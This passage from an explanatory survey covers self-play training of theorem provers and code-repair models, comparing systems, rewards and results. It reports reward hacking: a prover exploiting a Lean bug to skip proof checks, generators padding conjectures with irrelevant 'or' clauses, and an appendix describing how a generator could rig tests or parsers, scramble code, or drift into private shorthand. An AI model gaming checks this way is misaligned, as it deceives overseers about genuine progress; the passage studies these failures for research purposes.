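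The software around the kernel is less reliable. Rute (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* how DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, learned to exploit a fault in Lean 4.9.0. A particular combination of commands made Lean skip the kernel check without reporting that the proof was incomplete, and at least three of the model's proofs relied on this. Morrison (2025), a Lean developer, classifies the fault as a dropped error message and notes that Lean has reported the error since version 4.13.0.

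In September 2026, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits (2026), described another fault. Lean's definition of one text-handling function disagreed with the compiled code for it, which made it possible to derive a contradiction and, from that, prove anything. Listing the axioms behind the proof reveals the exploit. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, checks the axioms behind every proof it finds and accepts only Lean's three standard ones.

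These checks don't measure a theorem's value. If a theorem's premises contradict each other, Lean accepts a proof of any conclusion. Adding "or" and any other claim, however irrelevant, to a provable statement also leaves it provable.

### The Self-play Theorem Prover

A generator is useful because hard theorems give a learner very little to learn from. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), which introduced the Self-play Theorem Prover, measured this partway through training in Isabelle, another proof language. The model wrote 2.5 million proofs for 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and 131 were correct, but it could prove at least 47% of the conjectures its generator wrote.

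Each round goes like this:

1. The generator sees a proved theorem, its proof and a lemma (a smaller result) used in that proof. It writes a related conjecture.
2. The learner attempts the conjecture 32 times.
3. The system keeps conjectures that the learner proves at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, provided the proof uses the lemma.
4. It discards the fifth of these with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement.
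5. It weights the rest so that their mix of topics resembles that of the human-written statements still unproved, and trains the generator to produce more like them.

Step 4 filters out what Dong and Ma call "artificially hard" conjectures, since a long statement with a short proof is probably padded. Step 5 is meant to stop the generator from producing only one kind of high-scoring conjecture.

The system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection translated from ordinary mathematical language, compared with 13.2% for the previous best method. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and judged 13 of them unprovable, often because a premise was missing. Including the conjectures in the final training raised scores on two other collections by two to three percentage points, which suggests that the skills they taught carried over.

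However, the filter always removes the worst fifth of the conjectures, so if nearly all of them become padded, most of the padded ones will get through.

Generators can also drift towards easy problems. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Minimo that began with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic. At first, it could prove only 10–20% of its conjectures. When the generator learned only from whether those proof attempts succeeded, it ended up proposing easy conjectures. The researchers fixed this by also training on facts that the model had proved by accident. For example, a failed attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may establish that 2 + 1 = 3. With hundreds of these extra facts from each search, the conjectures kept getting harder over five rounds.

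### Adding a guide

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) tests what happens to such a generator over many more rounds. The team includes both creators of the Self-play Theorem Prover. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2: a learner, a generator, and a guide that scores the generator's conjectures and stays fixed throughout training.

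The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, which ranged from school to undergraduate mathematics. The researchers had removed theorems that existing models found easy or judged to be false. In each round:

1. The generator sees each target that the learner has never proved, and writes one simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The learner makes eight attempts at every target and every new conjecture, and Lean checks them.
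3. The learner trains on its correct proofs, leaving out any problem that it solved more than half the time.
4. The guide scores each conjecture, and the generator trains on the resulting reward.

The generator's reward is a product:

reward = difficulty × guide's score

Difficulty is the usual difficulty reward, 1 − s, except that it is also zero if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% in that round. The guide's score is

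relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance, scored from 0 to 5, measures how much the conjecture would help with its target. Complexity ranges from 0 for a single clear conclusion to 4 for a messy one made of unrelated claims. Redundancy is 1 if the conjecture has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero, however difficult the conjecture is. The highest possible score is 8.

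A copy of the target gets a relevance score of zero. It would usually get no reward anyway, because the learner has never proved that target. Together, these remove most of the incentive to return a theorem with the names changed, as the generator in *CompassPlay* did.

### A hard conjecture that loses to an easier one

Suppose the learner cannot yet prove this target, for positive numbers x, y and z:

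x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ ≥ xyz(x + y + z)

The generator might propose any of three conjectures:

- **Clean:** a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca.
- **Untidy:** if x, y and z are positive and x + 1 is also positive, then either x³ + y³ + z³ ≥ 3xyz or x³ + y³ + z³ ≥ x²y + y²z + z²x.
- **Cluttered:** x⁵ < y − 4, or z³ = 7y, or x⁴ + y⁴ ≥ 2x²y², or x + z < 1.

The learner can prove the target by using the clean conjecture twice. Substituting x², y² and z² for a, b and c gives x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ ≥ x²y² + y²z² + z²x². Substituting xy, yz and zx then shows that the right-hand side is at least xyz(x + y + z).

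The untidy conjecture is about similar inequalities, but it has a pointless premise and two alternative conclusions. The cluttered one is true only because its third part always holds, and the learner has to find that part among the distractions. With made-up solve rates and plausible scores from the guide, the rewards would be as follows, assuming that none of the three is among the easiest 30%:

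| Conjecture | Attempts that succeed | Difficulty | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 4 |
| Untidy | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 2.25 |
| Cluttered | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 (complexity 4) | 0 |

If the reward depended only on difficulty, the order would be reversed. The generator could take any theorem that the learner can prove and attach more alternatives with "or". The result would still be true, but the learner might find it harder to prove. The generator could therefore lower the solve rate without making the problem impossible.

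### The main result

Bailey and colleagues mainly report the share of targets the learner has proved at least once. They compared their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, using the strongest of three algorithms they tested. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the ceiling its score was approaching. The estimated ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, which they describe as 7% higher than for reinforcement learning alone.

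The ordinary method left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play had proved almost a tenth of these after 8 million attempts. The comparison slightly favors Self-Guided Self-Play, because it had more attempts and because the researchers chose these targets on the basis that the first run of the ordinary method had failed to prove them. A second run of the ordinary method might also prove a few of them.

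The small learner also proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. By then the small learner had practised on the same targets for about 200 rounds, so it isn't generally the stronger prover.

The Self-play Theorem Prover did better early on, but the new system overtook it after about a million attempts.

### Removing one part at a time

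The researchers then trained three reduced versions to see which parts mattered. None of the three used the guide:

| Version | Generator sees unproved targets | Generator is trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Highest, with a fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| Without the guide | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | Yes | No | Better than reinforcement learning alone |
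| Without targets | No | Yes | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

Without the guide, the generator learned to produce cluttered conjectures. Nearly all of them came to have conclusions joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and their conclusions grew almost ten times as long as those of the targets. With the guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

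The unguided generator gave the learner more solvable problems to train on, yet the learner proved fewer targets. Anyone monitoring only the number of usable problems would have concluded that training had improved.

The version without targets did worse. Its prompt asked only for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics, and its reward depended only on difficulty. It produced plenty of hard, provable theorems, but practising on them did not help the learner with the targets. These conjectures were unrepresentative because nothing connected them with the theorems the learner was supposed to prove.

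The version without the guide kept the unproved targets in its prompts, and it clearly outperformed reinforcement learning. Showing the generator a target therefore seems to matter more than the guide. The targets anchor the generator, as the human-written questions do in R-Few.

### Frozen generators

A simple way to stop a generator from drifting is to freeze it. Bailey and colleagues tried this with the targets still in the prompt. Freezing helped at first, but the learner soon mastered the kinds of theorem the generator tended to write. The number of useful conjectures fell, and training increasingly resembled reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

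The frozen generator did worse overall than the generator trained without a guide, even though the trained one eventually filled its conjectures with clutter. A generator that adapts can therefore be useful despite its faults, at least over the length of this experiment.

AlphaProof shows that a frozen generator can still be useful when it produces enough variety. When an ordinary search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof prompts a Gemini language model with fixed weights for variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. The prompts draw on 791 examples of problems and their variants. The model then generates more variants from the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. Hubert and colleagues report that this produces hundreds of thousands of distinct variants for each target. The frozen generator in the smaller system wrote only one conjecture per target in each round.

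AlphaProof then trains on the variants along with the target. It tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so even a false variant can provide practice. It solved 43.7% of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with a search that took 12 processor-hours per problem. Training on variants for 500 processor-days per problem raised this to 58.3%.

Some of that gain may come from using 1,000 times as much computation. Lengthening the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, had already added 10.5 percentage points. Still, AlphaProof used the method to prove three problems from the 2024 Olympiad, each after two or three days of training. Its generator's task was easier in one respect, because AlphaProof stops working on a target and its variants as soon as it has a proof.

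### A learner that becomes too predictable

The generator can also fail because of how the learner trains. Bailey and colleagues replaced their learner's training algorithm with CISPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. The learner soon began giving nearly the same proof every time, a change known as entropy collapse.

Eight copies of one proof either all succeed or all fail. Solve rates therefore clustered at 0 and 1, where the difficulty reward is zero. Even well-chosen conjectures now received no reward, so the generator could not learn which conjectures were better. The final result was essentially the same as with CISPO and no generator.

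With the original algorithm, the learner's attempts stayed varied and the generator kept learning. The researchers suggest that CISPO could still work with an entropy bonus, like the one that helped PAIRED, or a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

### How much the guide adds

The evidence that the guide prevents clutter is much stronger than the evidence that it raises the ceiling. The two fitted ceilings, 67.1% and 65.5%, differ by 1.6 percentage points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve 100 times, each time on a random half of the data, the ceiling varied by 1.1%. They advise caution about differences smaller than that, and the difference here is only slightly larger. The refits also reuse data from a single training run, so they do not measure how much the result would change if the whole experiment were repeated.

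The scores are more direct evidence that the guide helps, because the full system was ahead throughout training. But the clutter became severe only after about 4 million attempts, so it cannot explain the earlier lead. The guide's preference for relevant conjectures may have helped from the start.

Shorter experiments could easily miss this problem, because a generator can take a long time to learn to exploit a difficulty reward. Minimo trained for five rounds and the Lean version of the Self-play Theorem Prover for 48, while Self-Guided Self-Play ran for more than 200.

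The researchers' main hypothesis is that a language model can judge whether a smaller problem will help with a larger one. Their test is less clean than it first appears, because during a long trial run people read the generated conjectures, noted their faults and revised the guide's instructions to penalise those faults. The final instructions specifically penalise conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses, so it isn't surprising that such conclusions stayed rare.

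A simple rule limiting the number of "or" clauses might have achieved part of the same effect. A proper test of the hypothesis could compare the guide with such a rule, or score relevance and complexity in separate runs. Another useful test would be whether the guide detects a kind of clutter that its instructions do not describe.

### Many theorems from few ideas

A guide that scores conjectures one at a time cannot detect whether they all exercise the same idea. Chen and Li (2026) address this in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two if any model of a given type would have nearly the same chance of proving both. If the network is well connected and some further assumptions hold, a generator that moves at random from known theorems to their neighbours makes the number of provable theorems grow exponentially.

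That growth may have little value, because a learner could keep proving longer and longer sums without learning any other mathematics. Chen and Li note that both Minimo and the Self-play Theorem Prover had trouble with needlessly complicated conjectures, and propose rewarding diversity instead of quantity.

Their measure starts from the theorems in the training set and takes a few random steps through the network. It is high when these walks end in many different places. In the simplest case, where every theorem has the same number of neighbours, it equals

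1 / Σ p²

where p is the share of walks that end at a given theorem and the sum runs over all theorems. If the walks end evenly on 100 theorems, the measure is 100. If half of them end on one theorem and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99, it is only about 4.

The proposed generator chooses neighbours that maximise this measure. It might complement a guide, which scores each conjecture individually, because the measure applies to the mixture as a whole. However, the theory assumes that a system can efficiently find the neighbours of any theorem, which would be hard for a real system.

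### Why a frozen guide may be outgrown

The guide in Self-Guided Self-Play is a copy of the starting model with a little extra training in how to format its scores. It doesn't improve after that, while the learner and generator do. This caused no visible problems in the main run, where the guide's average score stayed high throughout.

The guide could misjudge lemmas for harder targets, because to recognise a useful lemma it must predict roughly how the target's proof might go. Suppose a theorem about whole numbers has a proof that passes through geometry, and the starting model hasn't learned the connection. The guide might give a clean geometric lemma 1 for relevance and 4 overall. It could give a familiar-looking lemma about whole numbers 4 for relevance and 7 overall, even though that lemma doesn't help with the proof. The generator would then learn to avoid the geometric route, even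 if the learner had become good enough to follow it.

A generator that trains for long enough against a fixed guide might also learn to exploit it. The opponents that beat KataGo found its weaknesses by training against a frozen copy. The generator could similarly learn to produce a form of clutter that the guide scores highly because the instructions don't mention it.

Bailey and colleagues think the hardest problems will require a guide that learns. They suggest giving it examples of conjectures that were soon followed by a proof of their target. But there may be hundreds of conjectures for a target by the time the learner proves it, and the most recent one may not be the one that helped.

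## Bugs invented to train a code repair model

A model can practise repairing code by breaking working programs and then trying to fix them. As the generator, it edits a program until at least one test fails, and as the learner, it has to make the tests pass again. The original program is a correct repair, so an ordinary bug made this way can always be fixed, much as Alice's demonstration showed that a task was possible. The tests determine whether a bug exists and whether a repair works, but not whether a programmer would ever make that mistake.

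Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* that their bug generator drifted towards unrealistic bugs, and they used a small set of reference bugs to correct this. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on generated bugs. They used no reference bugs, and their model became much better at fixing real issues reported by people.

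### Injected bugs and real ones

Researchers knew that artificial bugs could mislead a model before anyone trained a language model this way. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reported that models trained to detect injected bugs were more than 90% accurate on other injected bugs, but in real repositories fewer than one in ten of their alarms was correct.

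To find out why, they changed one detector's test in two steps. Replacing the injected bugs with real ones lowered the share of correct alarms by 7% and the share of bugs it caught by 56%. They then added correct code until bugs were about as rare as in real repositories, where one estimate puts the ratio at 1 to 2,000, and only 3% of the alarms were correct. The detector therefore did worse both because real bugs differed in kind from the injected ones and because they were rarer, as in the earlier code-review example. A detector trained on bugs chosen by BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to inject, lost accuracy in a similar way.

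He and colleagues got better results by training first on many injected bugs and then on a few hundred real ones among a large amount of correct code. Either stage alone did worse, and so did mixing the two.

How a bug comes about also affects how useful it is for training. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, asked a coding agent either to introduce a bug on purpose or to add a new feature, which sometimes broke existing tests by accident. The accidental bugs covered a more even range of types, closer to the range in human code. Training on them gave a 2% better score with about half as much data. But they were less realistic in size. They changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for deliberate bugs and 1.2 for the real issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 software issues that engineers have checked.

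### A reward without a term for realism

Choi and colleagues used one seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, in both roles. The generator receives a programming task and a correct solution, and may edit the text of the solution however it likes. It writes four candidate bugs per task, and the learner makes four attempts to repair each valid one. A valid bug is a program that runs but fails at least one test. The generator's reward is

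- −1 if the bug is invalid
- −0.2 if the learner always fails or always succeeds
- 1 if the learner's solve rate is between 25% and 75%.

With four attempts, the solve rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so every bug the learner repairs one, two or three times earns the full reward.

In a program that averages a list of numbers, a programmer might forget that the list can be empty or stop the loop one item early. The generator could also write a bug that no programmer would, such as reversing the list twice, adding the length of a variable's name to the total and then subtracting most of it. All of these bugs earn the generator the same reward if each one makes a test fail and the learner repairs it half the time. The generator is prompted to write subtle bugs that preserve the program's overall structure, but its reward does not depend on whether it does.

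The strange bug is valid but unrepresentative, so a filter for validity would let it through. To discourage such bugs, the system needs some information about the bugs that people and language models produce.

### The same tasks with different bugs

To measure the drift, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench, a benchmark in which the programming tasks and tests stay the same and only the origin of the bug changes. It has four sources:

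- **Human:** annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution.
- **Human-edited:** annotators edited an incorrect solution written by the language model GPT-5-mini.
- **Qwen-7B:** a small language model tried to solve the task and got it wrong.
- **GPT-OSS-20B:** a stronger language model tried and got it wrong.

One task is to add up each row of a table, run a standard statistical analysis on the totals and plot the share of variance it explains. In the human bug, the analysis is set to use ten components instead of one. The human-edited program plots the variance itself instead of the share. Both language models added up the columns instead of the rows.

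The main test uses the same 127 tasks for every source, so each task is worth about 0.8 percentage points. Before training, the model repaired 58.3% of the human bugs but only about 7% of the errors from either language model. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also repaired more of the human bugs (67.7%) than of the Qwen-7B errors (44.9%). One likely reason is that a human bug is only a few edits away from a correct program, whereas a language model's error may come from a basic misunderstanding of the task.

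Two annotators wrote the human bugs on purpose, following instructions to imitate realistic errors, so these bugs are not a perfect sample of real mistakes. The language models' errors are more natural in this respect because they arose in attempts to solve the task.

### An early gain and a later decline

The competition between generator and learner worked as intended. Successive generators produced harder bugs for a fixed learner, and successive learners got better at repairing bugs from a fixed generator. On BugSourceBench, however, the learner improved early in training and then got worse, especially on human and human-edited bugs.

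The final scores were as follows:

| Source of the bugs | No training | Frozen generator, plus reference bugs | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Human-edited | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The learner's score on human bugs declines from its own peak, but in this table self-play still finishes 5.4 points, or about seven tasks, above the untrained model. The researchers used 81 separate tasks to choose which version of each model to test, which may have hidden some of the later decline.

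Another of their experiments compared one shared set of weights with separate weights for the two roles. Using separate weights did not remove the drift. Self-play with shared weights scored only 31.7% on human bugs and 20.9% on average, much worse than in the main result. Choi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Anchored self-play scored nearly the same in both experiments, so ordinary self-play may be less repeatable.

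With a different starting model, DeepSeek-Coder, self-play lowered the score on human bugs from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of one task. So the drift seems real, but the harm it does varies widely between experiments.

### Anchoring the generator and the learner

Anchored self-play uses 900 reference bugs. They come in equal numbers from the four sources, but from different tasks than the test bugs, and they serve as an anchor in two ways.

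The generator gets a bonus for bugs that resemble the reference bugs. A separate model turns each edit, the difference between the correct program and the buggy one, into a list of numbers that represents its content. The system uses these lists to measure how close a new edit is to its five nearest neighbours among the reference edits. It then subtracts the running average for the generator's recent edits, so a bug earns a bonus only if it is closer to the reference edits than that average.

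The bonus is small compared with the rest of the reward, but it can have a large effect because training compares the four bugs written for the same task and rescales the differences between their rewards. Without the bonus, four bugs in the right range of difficulty would all earn a reward of 1, and the generator would learn nothing from them. The bonus gives the most familiar-looking bug the highest reward, and the rescaling turns even a slight lead into a strong signal.

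Some reference bugs also replace generated bugs during training, so the learner still practices on realistic bugs even if the generator's bugs become less realistic.

The researchers tested each part separately:

| Training | Average solve rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with reference bugs in the learner's training | 29.5% |
| Self-play with the similarity bonus | 30.9% |
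| Both | 36.1% |

Alone, the two parts add 0.4 and 1.8 points, but together they add 7.0. The average covers 508 repairs, so the 0.4 points amount to only two repairs and could easily be chance, while the combined gain is about 36 repairs. The learner with a frozen generator also trained on reference bugs and averaged only 27.9%, so seeing those bugs does not alone explain the gain. Choi and colleagues suggest that the two parts address different failures, one in what the generator writes and one in what the learner practises.

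Most of the gain over ordinary self-play was on errors made by language models. On human bugs, where the drift had been most visible, the final scores differ by only 1.3 points, or less than two tasks.

Restricting the generator was a poor substitute for an anchor. When one experiment limited it to a list of mechanical changes to the program's structure, the average fell to about 23%, below the untrained model's. A short list of permitted edits prevents bizarre bugs, but it also leaves out most of the mistakes that people and language models make.

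Anchoring helped less on an outside benchmark, DebugBench. Of 1,340 buggy Python programs from DebugBench, the untrained model repaired 55.0%, self-play 58.7% and anchored self-play 60.3%. When the researchers trained on some DebugBench tasks and tested on others, the gap was much wider, with self-play at 58.7% and anchored self-play at 66.3%.

### Choosing the reference bugs

The choice of reference bugs also influences which repairs the learner gets better at. Choi and colleagues repeated the training with only human bugs or only language models' errors in the reference set:

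| Reference bugs | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| Language models only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| All four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

(The averages here come from the four scores in each row. The paper's own table appears to swap the first two.)

Human references gave the best result on human bugs, but beat the full mixture by only about three tasks. On language models' errors, the mixture beat the set made up entirely of such errors, so variety in the references seems to help, as well as similarity to the test bugs. A reference set of just 50 bugs was enough to improve the results.

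Someone training a repair model for a particular company could anchor the bug generator to that company's past bugs. This would help if the record is representative, but a record of only the bugs that people noticed and reported will bias the generator towards those.

### A bug package from a real repository

Self-play SWE-RL, by Wei and colleagues, works on whole software repositories instead of single functions. Its 32-billion-parameter model starts with a ready-to-run copy of a repository. It gets no bug reports or instructions for finding and running the tests.

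As generator, the model explores the repository and produces a package of five files:

- a script that runs the chosen tests
- a list of the test files
- a parser, which is a program that reads the test output and records which tests passed
- a patch, or set of changes, that introduces the bug
- a patch that removes or weakens tests, so that the bug escapes notice.

Suppose the repository is a calendar program. The generator might delete the leap-year rule from one file and a time-zone conversion from another, then delete the tests that cover them. The learner receives the damaged repository and a patch that restores the deleted tests. It has to change the code until those tests and the others in the package pass.

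The system first erases the repository's history, so the learner cannot look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before grading, so the learner gains nothing by tampering with them.

A package enters training only if it passes seven checks:

1. The listed test files exist in the original repository and include all those that the generator weakened.
2. The parser correctly reports a pass or a failure for each test.
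3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug changes at least a set number of code files.
5. Enough of the tests that used to pass now fail.
6. Weakening the tests makes some of the failures disappear.
7. Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass.

The last check rejects packages padded with irrelevant changes, but it also rejects some good bugs. If two files each contain a fault that breaks the same test, repairing only one leaves the test failing, so the check rejects the package.

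The generator earns −1 for a package that fails the checks and −0.8 for a bug that the learner always or never repairs. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solve rate over eight attempts. This formula is the difficulty reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so the average reward is highest at the same solve rate as in *Absolute Zero*, about 26%.

When the learner fails to repair a bug, the damaged code and the learner's mistaken changes together become a new problem, called a higher-order bug. Like the accidental bugs in *BugPilot*, these mistakes come from an attempt to write working code. The system stops after one such round because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

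### Gains on human-written issues

After 150 training steps, the model's score had risen by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, where evaluation noise is about 2 points, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 issues. Throughout training, the self-play model also scored higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same repositories, even though the ordinary method had bug descriptions and tests prepared by people.

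During self-play, the learner never saw problems described in ordinary language, as the test problems are. Its skill therefore carried over to a different way of stating the problem.

The generator's instructions clearly affected how much the learner improved. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the generator to introduce bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the learner improved least. Telling the generator to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. The best results came from mixing removals with bugs made by undoing past changes from the repository's history. Many of those changes had been bug fixes, so undoing them brought back mistakes programmers had really made.

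Self-play also beat training on repairs alone, even though the repair-only model was trained on valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs. Those bugs did not adapt to the model as it learned, and it was not trained to find tests or break code. A model trained only to inject bugs got worse at repairing them.

The solve rate, the adversarial part of the generator's reward, contributed very little to the gain. A simpler reward, which gave 1 for any package that passed the checks and −1 for any other, did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy number gives the generator too little information about what makes a bug hard. The generator still changed during training because it shared its weights with the learner.

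Other teams have since obtained smaller improvements with the method. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, adapted it to a nine-billion-parameter model, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 47.0% in three rounds and levelled off at 48.0% by the fifth. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, started from only 101 past issues, and their model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%. That gain is about as large as the variation between their evaluation runs.

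Liang and colleagues also looked at why so few generated bugs were useful. Their learner made four attempts at each of 63 valid bugs. It never repaired 47 of them, always repaired 3 and sometimes repaired 13. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, so these 17 were blind spots that a somewhat better programmer could fix. The researchers briefly trained the learner to imitate the stronger model's repairs and then retested it on five of these bugs, three of which it could now sometimes repair.

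### How a generator could win without teaching anything

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues conclude that a very capable generator could earn the maximum reward indefinitely while the learner learned nothing useful. It would only need a problem that the learner solves at the target rate, whatever the learner does.

The simplest way is to write a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26% of the time, like the coin toss discussed earlier. Requiring the test to give the same result whenever it runs on the same code would rule this out.

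The generator could get round that rule by calculating the "random" result from the text of the code. Each repair would then get the same result every time, but results would vary between repairs, and about 26% of repairs would pass. Even if the original program also has to pass, the generator can write an exception for it into the test. Preventing this requires giving the generator no control over the tests.

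Even with fixed tests, the generator could plant the random failure in the program and then scramble the whole codebase so thoroughly that the learner could not find it. Wei and colleagues see no sure way to prevent this if the generator can write any program.

Self-play SWE-RL only partly prevents this. The test files must come from the original repository, but the generator writes the script that runs them and the parser that reads the results. A rigged parser could have much the same effect as a random test. In anchored self-play, the tests come with each task and the generator cannot change them.

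A more ordinary danger, which the researchers call tunnel vision, is that the generator finds one way to adjust difficulty and uses nothing else, so the problems keep getting harder but the learner practises the same few skills. The generator could set longer and longer multiplications, or hide the same type of bug more and more deeply. It could also chain several tasks together and require the learner to solve them all. If the learner solves each task 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of about 26%. Once the learner reaches 90%, the generator can extend the chain to 13 tasks to bring the solve rate back to about 25%.

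The following table pairs each strategy with the countermeasure that fits it best:

| Strategy | Countermeasure | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A test that passes at random | Require the same result for the same code | Results calculated from the code's text |
| A test that depends on the code's text | Keep the generator away from the tests | Random failures inside the program |
| A random failure in scrambled code | Keep the generator close to its original instructions | The strategy itself, if training goes on long enough |
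| One way of adjusting difficulty | Base problems on large and varied real data, and limit self-play | Narrow practice within that data |

Limiting self-play is unusual advice, because in Go a program generally gets stronger the longer it trains against itself. Here, the generator's best strategy is bad for the learner, so Wei and colleagues do not want the generator to find it. They want it to learn to pass the checks and estimate difficulty roughly, without straying far from its instructions. They add that a generator with no information about its training set-up, however capable, might never work out these strategies. That is weak protection, since reinforcement learning can also reward a trick the model finds by accident.

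If the generator described its bugs in words, the two roles could also drift into a private shorthand that no longer resembled the way people write. The researchers recommend against training language skills through self-play unless the model also keeps learning from current human writing. Their system avoids the problem by using tests to describe the bugs. When they tried generating written bug reports, the reports copied the tests, made little sense and became nearly identical.

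### Why one system drifted and the other transferred

The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the model trained with ordinary self-play also finished better at fixing human bugs than its starting model, at least in the main experiment. They could see a decline because they tracked each source of bugs separately during training. Wei and colleagues measured success on real issues but did not break it down by type of bug or measure how closely the generated bugs resembled real ones. Their generator may have drifted in some respects while the total score kept rising.

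The kinds of edits a generator is allowed to make probably matter too. The generator that drifted could rewrite a short function in any way that broke a test. The one in Self-play SWE-RL was instructed to remove code or undo past changes, and its bugs had to affect several files and pass seven checks. Restrictions alone do not explain the better result, since bugs made from a list of mechanical edits made Choi and colleagues' learner worse. Undoing a past change is a more useful restriction because it restores code that people once wrote.

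Real repositories add variety that is hard to get from 900 short programming tasks. When Wei and colleagues asked the generator for bugs in the same repositories without further guidance, the bugs became trivial, but the learner still improved. This suggests some of the benefit comes from working in real code, whatever the quality of the bugs.

The pressure on the generator also differed. In Self-play SWE-RL, removing the solve rate from the reward hardly changed the results, so the generator was probably doing little to exploit the learner's weaknesses. A stronger signal or much longer training might produce more drift. Wei and colleagues could not test this at larger scale because training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish.

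No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and the two systems also differ in model size and type of task. A useful comparison would let the generator in Self-play SWE-RL make any edit and then track the learner's score on bugs from several sources.

Using real repositories does not guarantee relevant bugs either. Xiao and colleagues compared several generator rewards in such repositories. A reward that favoured bugs the learner solved about half the time often selected problems that depended on obscure details of software libraries. The learner sometimes solved these by luck but learned nothing it could use elsewhere. Rewards based only on difficulty led to scores between 47.4% and 48.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while a reward tied to a separate set of trusted repair tasks led to 50.4%. These gaps are about as large as the evaluation noise that Wei and colleagues report for that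 benchmark, so the selected problems are better evidence than the scores that difficulty-based rewards can favour irrelevant bugs.

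## Generators paid for the learner's progress

A generator's reward can also depend on how much practice on its problems improves the learner's performance on a trusted set of target problems. This builds the target distribution into the reward. If practice makes no difference, the generator gets no reward, however hard the problems were. In the earlier example of exercises for programmers, the text-scrambling puzzles would bring the generator little reward unless they also helped with ordinary code.

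The obstacle is cost, because someone has to find out whether each problem helps.

### Training a copy of the learner

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measured progress directly. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one as generator and one as learner. The targets are competition mathematics problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to build on. Each round goes like this:

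1. The generator writes 256 questions with answers, and the system divides them into four batches of 64.
2. Four copies of the learner train briefly on each batch.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the target problems.
4. Every question in a batch earns the same reward, which is the average rise in accuracy of that batch's four copies.
5. The generator trains on these rewards, and the learner returns to its earlier state.

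When the average reward over three rounds passes one percentage point, a copy of the learner trained on the best batch becomes the new learner. Training on later questions then has to improve on the new learner's performance.

The generator is never given a target problem. Its prompt lists only topics such as algebra and geometry. In early tests, when the prompt also included example questions, the generator often copied them.

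This reward is coarse. One more correct answer out of 64 raises a copy's accuracy by 1.6 points, which raises the batch's reward by 0.4 points after averaging over four copies. An excellent question in a poor batch also receives no more reward than the other questions in it.

### Problems with no success in 128 attempts

To test the questions, Sundaram and colleagues collected the batches that had produced a new learner. They trained fresh learners on these questions and half of the target problems, then tested them on the other half. The table gives the share of test problems that a learner solved at least once in 32 attempts, for two collections of competition problems:

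| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
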